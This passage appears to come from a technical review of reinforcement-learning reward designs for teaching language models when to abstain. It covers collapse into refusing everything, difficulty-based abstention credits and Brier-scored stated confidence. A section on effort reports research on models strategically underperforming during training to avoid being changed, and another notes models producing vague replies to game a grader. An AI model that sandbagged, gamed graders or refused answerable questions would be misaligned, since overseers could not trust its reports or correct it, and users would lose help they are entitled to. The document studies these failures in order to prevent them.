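The control runs used the same questions and random numbers, but rewards on the hard questions had no effect on training. The anchor still applied to every question. The model kept answering the reliable questions in these runs, so the penalties on hard questions must have made it stop answering the reliable ones in the original runs.

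Che and colleagues also measured the gradients, which show how strongly each part of the training objective pushes the weights to change. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero on a fixed set of test questions and the anchor's gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$, as the theory predicts. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, started out more cautious. When allowed to abstain, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered at some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer. This single run shows that recovery is possible, but not how often or how soon to expect it. Few developers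 would choose to wait that long, and most of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs lasted only 100 to 160 steps.

These results may not generalise far, because both models are from the Qwen2.5 family, all the questions were short, and the researchers chose the mixture to produce the effect. The automatic grader also missed some right answers, but correcting for that raises the average accuracy on the mixture only to about 46%, still far below 82%. The mathematical proof covers a simplified model. The evidence is experimental for ordinary language models, in which the same weights determine both whether the model answers and what it answers.

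Che and colleagues also didn't test free-form refusals, where the model can reason first and then write that it doesn't know. This matters for agents, which can admit inability at any point in a long attempt. Bottman and Oblomkov's runs on grade-school maths suggest that a model can collapse into refusing without a special refusal symbol, since theirs gave "I don't know" as its answer. In the two runs with a penalty of about 9, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. A model that followed that threshold would have declined many of them, but probably not nearly all.

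### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

Che and colleagues see no conflict between their theory and TruthRL's success. At a penalty of 1, the intended threshold is already 50%, so normalisation doesn't move it. TruthRL's questions also came with web pages, so answering everything may not have lost reward on average. They note that the average reward rises during a collapse too, so a rising reward in a run of ordinary length isn't evidence against their theory.

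The point about web pages fits the numbers, because Llama got about 53% of its CRAG answers right before training, just above the 50% threshold. The collapse with the rule-based grader also fits if that grader rejected enough right answers to bring the rewarded share below 50%. The point about rising rewards is less relevant, because Wei and colleagues measured coverage directly and found that their model still answered 76% of the questions.

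But web pages can't explain every success. *Strong yet Controllable* repeated TruthRL's training on three models without giving them documents to consult, and they still answered between 19% and 92% of the questions in each of three sets. On one set, PopQA, Qwen3-8B would have lost reward by answering everything, since before training it was wrong about half the time even on the 41% of questions where it was most certain. After training with an abstention credit of 0, it answered 20% of the PopQA questions and got about 69% of those right. The model was cautious, but it was clearly still choosing which questions to answer. So training doesn't always teach a model to refuse every question in a set, even when answering them all would lose reward.

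The size of the penalty may partly explain the difference. Che and colleagues used a penalty of 4.5 in their language-model experiments, and the maths runs that collapsed used about 9, while TruthRL used 1. However, a small penalty doesn't always prevent collapse, since Gao and colleagues saw models abstain on everything at a penalty of 1.

### What to plot during training

The average reward is a poor warning because it rises as the model collapses. Its final level is a little more informative. A model that refuses everything earns exactly the abstention credit, so a curve that flattens at that value is suspicious. But in the example with a penalty of 4.5, a model that had learned the right policy would earn only 0.15 more than the credit, which is hard to see on a chart that starts at −2.4.

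A more useful plot shows how often the model answers questions it is known to be able to solve. Before training, the developer can sample many answers to each of a few hundred questions and keep the questions where the model's accuracy is well above the threshold. During training, they can measure how often the model chooses to answer these questions, and separately force it to answer the same questions. If it answers less often but its forced answers are still right, it is over-abstaining. If the forced answers get worse too, it has lost some of its ability. Overall coverage doesn't distinguish these cases, and it should fall anyway if many training questions are too hard.

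The measurements need to start early. Che and colleagues' small model collapsed within ten steps, so a developer who checked every hundred steps would find out too late to intervene. Saving a copy of the model before introducing the penalty is also worthwhile. With free-form replies, the developer has to sample replies to estimate the probability of answering, because it can't be read from a single token.

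The share of groups in which every attempt abstained also helps show whether the model can still recover. The model learns nothing from these groups, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual loss and accuracy curves don't reveal them. The developer should count them separately from groups in which every attempt was right, which also teach the model nothing but are harmless.

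It also helps to plot the sizes of the reward and anchor gradients separately. Small gradients are normal when a model has finished learning. But if both are close to zero while the model refuses questions that it gets right when forced to answer, more training is unlikely to fix the problem soon. The developer should go back to the saved copy of the model and change the reward.

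## Making the abstention reward depend on how hard the task is

With a fixed reward, "I don't know" receives the same score on a question the model nearly always gets wrong as on one it nearly always gets right. A natural improvement is to give a high reward for abstaining on the hard question and a penalty for abstaining on the easy one. The developer only needs to know how often this particular model answers each question correctly, and can estimate that from the several attempts GRPO already makes.

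Three methods from 2026 base the abstention reward on how hard the task is. KARL (April) checks whether any attempt in the group was right, TIAR (May) uses the share of answers that were right, and AWA-RL (July) uses success rates measured on an earlier version of the model. KARL and AWA-RL kept more right answers than a fixed reward did, though much of that gain may come from other parts of their training. TIAR's gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

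### Paying for abstention only when every attempt fails

In KARL, Gao and colleagues treat a question as within the model's knowledge if the model answers it correctly in at least one of eight attempts. The rewards for all eight attempts depend on that result.

| Group of attempts | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | | 1 | −1 |

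KARL's designers wanted to avoid the early collapse they had seen under TruthRL's fixed rewards, which they call the "abstention trap". Before training, they sorted groups of attempts by the outcomes in each group. Among the groups that affect abstention, the most common kind had only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, rewarding abstention even slightly more than a wrong answer makes abstaining more likely.

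Because normalisation cancels the size of the reward difference, even a small difference can strongly affect training. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained search agents with standard GRPO and an error penalty of only 0.1. Within 50 steps, the agents were declining 61 to 79% of answerable questions.

KARL's rewards don't remove this push. In a group with no right answers, KARL gives abstentions 1 and wrong answers −1, while TruthRL gives them 0 and −1, and after normalisation the advantages are the same. The two schemes' advantages differ only in groups that contain at least one right answer, one wrong answer and one abstention. For example, in a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, an abstention has an advantage of 0.38 under TruthRL and −0.38 under KARL.

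Gao and colleagues remove the push toward abstaining by changing the training schedule. In the first half of training, half of the questions use an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group of attempts with only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect. The other questions use KARL's rewards, which keeps the model abstaining some of the time. In the second half, every question uses KARL's rewards. When the researchers used only the ordinary reward in the first half, the model stopped abstaining, so there were no abstentions to reinforce in the second half.

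They trained two open models on 19,200 factual questions, with a larger model as the grader. The table shows the percentages of test questions that each model got right, declined to answer and got wrong.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right / declined / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 |
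| TruthRL | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL's rewards from the start | 36.0 / 50.0 / 14.0 | |
| KARL with both stages | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL gave more right answers than TruthRL but also more wrong ones. This trade is worthwhile for Llama if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points, but for Qwen only if it loses less than about 0.75, so TruthRL scores higher on Qwen at its own penalty of 1. In the fourth row, KARL's rewards without the staging performed about as well as TruthRL, which suggests that the staging accounts for most of the difference between the two methods. Gao and colleagues didn't try the same stages with TruthRL's rewards, which would have shown how much the difficulty check adds.

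KARL did better than TruthRL on other subjects. On biomedical questions, TruthRL cut Llama's right answers from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised them slightly to 57.7%. But KARL needs hard training questions. When Llama could already answer about 90% of the training questions, it learned to decline almost nothing and got 51% of the test questions wrong.

The models also learned to exploit the grader. When a language model alone classified replies as right, wrong or abstentions, training encouraged vague replies that could pass as right if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. Gao and colleagues now search for fixed phrases such as "I don't know" before using the grader.

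### A credit that falls as the success rate rises

KARL treats a question the model gets right once in eight attempts like one it gets right seven times. *TIAR* uses a graded estimate instead. If $n_c$ answers in the group are right and $n_w$ are wrong, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{n_c}{n_c+n_w}$$

Abstentions don't count toward $\hat p$, the fraction of a group's answers that are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so abstaining avoids an average loss of $1-\hat p$ and gives up an average gain of $\hat p$. The paper sets the credit for abstaining to the difference, $1-2\hat p$. The table shows this credit for groups with four answers and four abstentions.

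| $\hat p$ | Average reward for answering | Credit $1-2\hat p$ | Advantage of abstaining, TruthRL | Advantage of abstaining, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

TIAR adds the credit to the abstention's advantage after normalisation, because adding it to the reward would shift the group's mean and standard deviation and so change the other attempts' advantages. In the second row, adding it to the reward would cut the advantage of the only right answer from 1.89 to 1.26, so the model would learn less from a rare success on a hard question. When the researchers added the credit to the reward, average accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% for TruthRL.

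The credit for abstaining is always the negative of the average reward for answering, so abstaining gets a higher reward than answering only when the success rate is below 50%, as under TruthRL. TIAR keeps this threshold but strengthens the incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it.

That doesn't prevent collapse. In the earlier mixture, the model has a 25% chance of being right on four-fifths of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest. With a penalty of 1 and no credit, answering everything earns 0.22 less per question than abstaining. With TIAR's credit, the gap doubles to 0.44. If the same weights decide whether to answer every question, as in Che and colleagues' theory of collapse, the shared push towards refusal also gets stronger. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzle models, the sharing was almost complete before reinforcement learning. An update on one class of puzzles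 moved the model's verdicts on the other class by about as much.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 factual questions, with eight attempts at each. They used the 31 question sets in AbstentionBench to compare TIAR with TruthRL and three methods that train on prepared examples. Their main measure, F1, is high only if the model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. The results below are for Llama, on one set from each category.

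| Why the model should abstain | F1, TruthRL → TIAR | Accuracy, TruthRL → TIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 95.8 → 97.9 | 87.0 → 87.0 |
| The intent is unclear | 84.5 → 84.6 | 71.7 → 70.7 |
| The model's information is out of date | 74.7 → 74.5 | 54.0 → 55.0 |
| Context is missing | 78.9 → 77.6 | 90.3 → 91.7 |
| The question has a false premise | 58.0 → 58.2 | 50.5 → 48.4 |
| The question is subjective | 74.8 → 76.2 | 70.7 → 70.7 |

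Over the whole benchmark, TIAR had the higher F1 on 17 of 31 sets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still do at least that well about a third of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, and runs may vary a lot. When the researchers multiplied the credit by 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, accuracy on the out-of-date questions was 54%, 37%, 56% and 55%. They attribute the drop at 0.3 to a weak adjustment that destabilises training, but chance variation between runs seems at least as likely. The paper doesn't report wrong answers separately, so we can't tell how many errors the extra credit prevented.

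### Success rates from an earlier checkpoint

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, developed AWA-RL for agents that search Wikipedia before they answer. First they test a version of the agent that never abstains on each training question and record its success rate $p$. They then train with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a starting credit for abstention of

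$$a = 1-p^{\gamma}$$

The formula treats any success rate $p$ below 0.05 as 0.05. The "courage" factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=1$, the formula is the same as TIAR's on a different scale, because adding 1 to TIAR's rewards and halving them turns $1-2p$ into $1-p$ and gives a wrong answer 0. A smaller $\gamma$ lowers the reward for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p$ is above $1-p^\gamma$, so the threshold is a success rate of 50% at $\gamma=1$, 38% at 0.5 and about 24% at 0.2.

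The method also corrects the credit if the agent refuses too often or too rarely. The expected refusal rate for a batch of questions is 1 minus the average of $p^\gamma$. If the actual rate is higher, the credit moves towards −1, and if it is lower, towards 1. Suppose the expected rate is 30% and a question's starting credit is 0.4. If the agent refuses 65% of the time, halfway between the expected rate and total refusal, the credit falls halfway to −1, reaching −0.3. If it refuses 15% of the time, half the expected rate, the credit rises halfway to 1, reaching 0.7. Zhang and colleagues average the deviation over successive batches and round it, so that brief fluctuations have little effect.

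They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions, with 16 attempts at each and a separate reward for citing the right documents. Some runs started from the released model and others from a version fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table shows average results on three sets of questions that require facts from several pages.

| Starting model | Credit for abstaining | Right | Declined | Wrong |
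|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Fixed at 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Released | Fixed at 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Released | AWA-RL, $\gamma=0.2$ | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuned | AWA-RL, $\gamma=0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
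| Fine-tuned | AWA-RL, $\gamma=1$ | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

With AWA-RL at $\gamma=0.2$, the agent trained from the fine-tuned model got 4 more right answers per 100 questions than with a fixed credit of 0.2, and about the same number of wrong ones. The benefit was smaller when the agent abstained more. Compared with a fixed credit of 0.6, $\gamma=1$ added about 2 right answers and 2 wrong ones per 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions instead of giving a credit, but the results were erratic. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, the agent trained from the released model declined 52% of test questions, while the one trained from the fine-tuned model declined 2%.

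The difference is most striking for the released model, where a fixed credit of only 0.05 made the agent refuse everything. The correction probably did more to prevent this than the credit for each question did. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, normalisation makes a credit of 0.4 push the agent toward abstaining just as strongly as a credit of 0.05. A credit below zero pushes the agent away from abstaining, and only the correction can make the credit negative. Zhang and colleagues report no run without the correction, so this is an inference.

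While the credit for abstaining is below zero, training discourages the agent from giving up, but it also favours guessing, because a wrong answer earns more than an honest refusal.

### When trying less raises the credit

KARL and TIAR estimate difficulty from the attempts they are training on, so a change in behaviour can change the estimate even if the model's ability stays the same. Under KARL, answering less often is enough to change the estimate. The table gives the success rate below which an abstention has a positive average advantage, assuming that every answer in the group has the same chance of being right.

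| Answers in a group of eight | KARL favours abstaining below |
|---|---|
| 7 | 22% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 1 | 50% |

When a model starts to abstain more, each group contains fewer answers and is less likely to include a right one. KARL is then more likely to treat the question as beyond the model, which encourages the model to abstain on easier questions as well.

TIAR avoids this problem by leaving abstentions out of its estimate, but careless answers still lower that estimate. Suppose an agent would succeed 60% of the time with full effort and 20% of the time with a quick try. If it switches to quick tries, TIAR's credit for abstaining rises from −0.2 to 0.6. AWA-RL's estimate wouldn't change, because it comes from a frozen checkpoint.

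Ordinary training gives the agent little reason to fail on purpose. GRPO scores each attempt separately, so a careless wrong answer gets the lowest reward in its group, and the higher credit goes to the attempts that abstained. An effort penalty could still make quick attempts attractive, and a model that understood how its training worked could deliberately lower its success rate.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a similar weakness in training where one model sets tasks for another and its reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. It argues that a sufficiently capable task-setter has several ways to maximise that reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

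The most direct research on deliberate underperformance is *Exploration Hacking*, by Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026). They use the term for a model strategically changing what it tries during training to influence what it learns. They fine-tuned models to do badly on chosen tasks, then tried to restore the lost performance with reinforcement learning. One of these models kept underperforming on a coding benchmark for more than 500 steps, while a model that was only told to underperform recovered within 100.

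Consistent failure was the hardest to undo through training. On a multiple-choice test, a model that always picked the shortest option didn't improve, while one trained to pick wrong answers rose from 25% accuracy to over 50%. If all the attempts at a question fail in the same way, they earn the same reward, so GRPO gives no training signal. KARL would treat the question as beyond the model's ability and reward abstaining on it. Models found it harder to resist training on tasks with several tests, because different attempts passed different tests and so earned different rewards.

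Current models seem unlikely to do this reliably on their own. Frontier models rarely underperformed to avoid being changed when the instructions said only that they were in training. When they found information about the training in files, a grader classified 18 to 23% of trials as exploration hacking. Many models reasoned about their training without acting on that reasoning. The experiments gave them motives such as avoiding retraining, and none offered a credit for abstaining.

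None of the studies of KARL, TIAR and AWA-RL measured deliberate underperformance, and their accuracy figures can't rule it out. KARL's Llama got 42.7% of questions right, compared with 56.3% for the version trained only to answer. The gap may come from questions the KARL model could have answered but didn't, or from questions it never learned to answer. Forcing both models to answer every question would help separate these explanations, but if the KARL model still scored lower, that wouldn't show whether it was failing on purpose.

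### Noisy and outdated estimates

A small group of attempts can also make an honest model look less capable than it is. The table shows how often all the attempts in a group fail, which is when KARL rewards abstention.

| Chance of success per attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

When Gao and colleagues cut the group from eight attempts to four, Llama's right answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2% and it declined to answer 57% of the questions. Increasing the group to 16 made little difference. TIAR works worst when only one attempt gives an answer. The estimate is then either 0 or 1, so the credit is most extreme when there is least evidence for it. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every group would make the credit less extreme. A single wrong answer would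 then give an estimate of one third and a credit of 0.33.

More attempts still can't show that a task is impossible. *REIN* (2026) uses a check like KARL's and describes the result as an estimate that depends on the current model, the number of attempts and the sampling settings. This limitation matters most for long, difficult tasks, where one success in a hundred attempts may be valuable but the agent would usually get KARL's highest reward for giving up.

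Zhang and colleagues excluded questions from training if their model failed them in every trial attempt, because such questions contribute little to learning when only right answers earn a reward. Excluding them also keeps the agent from practising abstention on the questions where it is most likely to need to abstain.

A frozen estimate of the success rate becomes outdated as the model improves. In one set of puzzle runs, Bottman and Oblomkov saw the success rate on new puzzles rise from 77% to about 86% in 160 steps. Suppose AWA-RL recorded a success rate of 20% on a question that the agent can now answer 60% of the time. With $\gamma=1$, abstaining still earns 0.8, while answering earns only 0.6 on average. With $\gamma=0.2$, abstaining earns about 0.28, so the agent does better to answer.

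The correction for refusals has the same weakness, because it calculates the expected refusal rate from the old success rates. If the agent improves and refuses less often, the correction raises the credit and encourages it to refuse again.

A developer could combine the two kinds of estimate by regularly measuring the current model with abstention switched off and basing the credit on the higher of the old and new success rates. The model then couldn't raise the credit above its original level by trying less, and real improvement would lower it. The measurements would require extra attempts. Taking the higher of two noisy estimates would also overstate the success rate on average, so the credit would tend to be too low, which would encourage some guessing on the hardest questions.

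## Scoring stated confidence instead of rewarding abstention

A developer can avoid choosing an abstention credit by having the model attempt every question during training and state how likely its answer is to be right. After deployment, a program withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold, and the user sees "I don't know" instead. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining, so one model can serve both a user who is happy with a 50% chance of a right answer and one who needs 95%. The model also can't learn to refuse everything, since training gives it no way to refuse.

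The reward has to make the model state its confidence honestly. It also has to keep the model trying to answer correctly, because a model could meet the first requirement by getting every answer wrong and reporting low confidence each time.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if any other statement gives a lower one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging forecasts. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns $1-(y-c)^2$. If its true chance of being right is $p$, it earns on average

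$$1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence $c$, and it is smallest when $c=p$. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 30% gives an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for 0% and 0.43 for 90%.

If the error weren't squared, training would push every confidence to 0% or 100%. With a score of 1 minus the absolute difference between $y$ and $c$, the same model would average 0.58 for saying 30% and 0.70 for saying 0%.

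The Brier score is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers discussed earlier. Suppose a right answer scores $1-t$, a wrong one scores $-t$ and a withheld one scores 0, so that answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above $t$. A program gives the answer whenever the stated confidence $c$ is above $t$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer scores $c-c^2/2$ and a wrong one scores $-c^2/2$. Doubling these scores gives $y-(y-c)^2$, which is 1 point for a right answer minus the squared error in the confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on randomly chosen thresholds was unstable, and derives a Brier-like reward by this kind of averaging instead.

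### Why honesty doesn't pay for effort

The Brier score alone can reward a model for getting worse. A model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence averages 0.79 out of 1. If its accuracy falls to 10% and it states 10% confidence, its average rises to 0.91, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score of 1.

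The remedy is to add a reward $\alpha$ for a right answer. The table shows the average score of a model that honestly states its chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

At $\alpha=2$, work that raises the chance of success from 10% to 30% adds 0.28 to the score, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for effort is below 0.28. At $\alpha=1$, the same work adds only 0.08.

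Che and colleagues show that $\alpha$ has to be greater than 1. For an honest model, the score rises with the chance of success $p$ at a rate of $\alpha-1+2p$. At $\alpha=1$ this rate is zero when $p=0$, so a model that always fails gains almost nothing from its first small improvement. Any larger $\alpha$ makes the rate positive for every $p$.

Even then, the confidence score weakens the incentive to try, because a model can effectively abstain by giving a throwaway answer with zero confidence. For a fair comparison, each scheme is rescaled so that a guaranteed success earns 1 more than a guaranteed failure reported honestly, and the effort penalty is set at 0.1. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, an attempt is worthwhile above a 10% chance of success. Adding the confidence score raises this minimum to about 17% at $\alpha=2$ and 32% at $\alpha=1$.

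The logarithmic rule cannot replace the Brier score here, even though it is also proper. It scores a model by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. With $\alpha=1$, a model that reports its confidence honestly gains by lowering its accuracy whenever that accuracy is below 27%. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 lowers the cutoff to 12%, but no fixed value of $\alpha$ removes it.

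### What economists know about paying for effort

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a forecaster can pay to learn more before making a forecast. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) states that the forecaster gathers information only if its cost is below the expected gain in score. That gain differs between scoring rules, even proper ones with the same highest and lowest scores.

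Suppose an agent thinks its patch has a 50% chance of working, and a quick test would move that estimate to either 40% or 60%. Under the Brier score, running the test raises the agent's average score by 0.01. If the agent instead bets on "works" or "doesn't work" and earns 1 for being right, the test raises its average from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain ten times as large. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) proves that a rule of this kind motivates effort best when the designer knows the forecaster's starting estimate. The paper calls the rule V-shaped because the expected score is lowest at the starting estimate and rises in a straight line on either side. But the bet reveals only whether the agent's estimate is above or below 50%, so a program couldn't use it to apply a 90% threshold.

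The Brier score can be far from the best rule in a particular case. But when the designer doesn't know the starting estimate, Li and colleagues show that it stays within a constant factor of the best single rule, which makes it a reasonable choice. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) look for the rule that performs best in its worst case. They find that quadratic rules like Brier's are optimal when each new piece of evidence changes the forecast only slightly, and that the logarithmic rule is optimal for someone estimating a success rate from repeated trials.

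In these models, effort improves the forecast but doesn't change the outcome. An agent's effort can do both. An agent whose patch has a 30% chance of working can raise its average Brier score from 0.79 to 1 by testing the patch until it knows whether it works. If it knows the patch is broken, repairing it doesn't raise the score any further. The Brier score therefore encourages the agent to check its work, but only $\alpha$ reliably encourages it to do the work well.

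*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies the closest human parallel, a programmer who predicts how long a task will take and also controls how fast it gets done. If the score depends only on the accuracy of the prediction, a programmer who predicted ten hours and finished in six scores best by pretending to work for four more. Bacon and colleagues show that the score must also fall as the completion time rises, whatever the prediction was. In training a model, the reward for a right answer similarly discourages the model from failing on purpose to match a low stated confidence.

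### What happened when researchers trained models this way

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the $\alpha=1$ reward, a method they call RLCR. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states its confidence. They used HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They also trained a separate model on maths. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

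| Test | Measure | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets | Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Accuracy barely changed on the kinds of questions used in training, so the weak incentive at $\alpha=1$ did no visible harm. That incentive would matter most on questions the model almost always gets wrong, and these averages could hide its effect there.

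Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the conventionally trained model to do this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. But it was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

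A low calibration error doesn't show that a confidence threshold will work well. A model that gave 62% confidence for every HotpotQA question would have almost no calibration error, yet no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, RLCR's confidence was higher for the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful, but a program that used RLCR's confidence to decide which answers to withhold would still withhold many right ones.

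Che and colleagues tested the method, with $\alpha$ set to 2, on the mixture of easy and hard questions that had made their models refuse everything. Coverage here is the share of reliable questions (those the model usually gets right) on which its confidence was above the threshold.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
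| 1.5B, after training (three runs) | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7B, after training (one run) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The theory explains the large contrast with the collapsed models. The Brier score pushes the stated confidence $c$ towards the true chance of being right $p$ with a strength of $2(p-c)$. If a model is right 90% of the time but its stated confidence is 0%, the push is 1.8, close to its maximum. When the model can choose to abstain, the push weakens as the model answers less often.

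A developer can bring the problem back by scoring confidence only above the threshold, reasoning that the program will withhold everything below it anyway. When Che and colleagues tried this in simulation, the stated confidences moved to the threshold and stayed there.

Che and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a model's confidence from its internal activations after it has read the question. They attribute the smaller model's remaining caution to the probe. The experiment supports scoring confidence in general, but because the models didn't put their confidence into words, it doesn't show that a model would learn to state the right number.

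### Changing how often a finished model answers

A developer can also apply a threshold to a model that never had this training. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues improved ten models' scores this way, but no score rose above zero. Moon's calibrated threshold worked poorly on a new set of questions.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt. The prompt asks the model to state its confidence, announces 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and adds five principles about truthfulness and evidence. If the model abstains, a second prompt makes it guess, which shows whether it withheld a right answer. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

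| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% |

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini gave about 9 fewer right answers and about 32 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Accepting only answers whose stated confidence passed a threshold did slightly better when the share of questions answered was the same, though I-CALM did better on the other two models tested, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B. Simply permitting "I don't know" made Llama decline 99.8% of the questions.

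Under the announced points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 70%, but about 64% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave under I-CALM were right. A model that estimated its chances accurately and followed that threshold would have been right on more than 70% of the questions it answered. So although the prompt made GPT-5 mini more selective, it did not make the model follow the stated points.

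Another option is to train a model once to follow any confidence threshold stated in its instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure of earlier attempts to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which usually cancels the size of the penalty, leaving the training signal the same at every threshold. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep those from dominating. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions declined by a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model declined questions at about the same rate at every threshold. This is stronger evidence than Che and colleagues had that the division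 cancels the size of the penalty, because it comes from training a whole model.

This model didn't collapse, even though it could abstain during training and faced penalties as high as 9. One likely reason is that many of its training prompts had low thresholds, and a tenth had a threshold of zero, so it kept practising answering.

He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR plus a threshold, averaging over thresholds from 0 to 90%. Over all the questions, RLCR scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.235 to 0.214) and lower at 30 billion (0.236 to 0.261). The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so thresholds of 81% and 89% would withhold the same answers. Their method responded to steps of a single point. Neither method was reliable on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the accuracy of the answers that the larger models gave was below the threshold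 by about 37 percentage points on average.

### Whether stated confidence is about being right

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that a language model's stated confidence, like a person's, can reflect its decision to stand by an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would come next. It then saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user and saying "I don't know".

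Kumaran measured how well the first rating predicted whether the answer was right and how well it predicted the later choice. For four models without extended reasoning, ratings on a verbal scale ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 53 to 65% of the time. The ratings predicted the later choice better, typically by 13 percentage points. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option, read directly from its output, ranked a right answer above a wrong one 62 to 80% of the time and predicted the later choice about equally well. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

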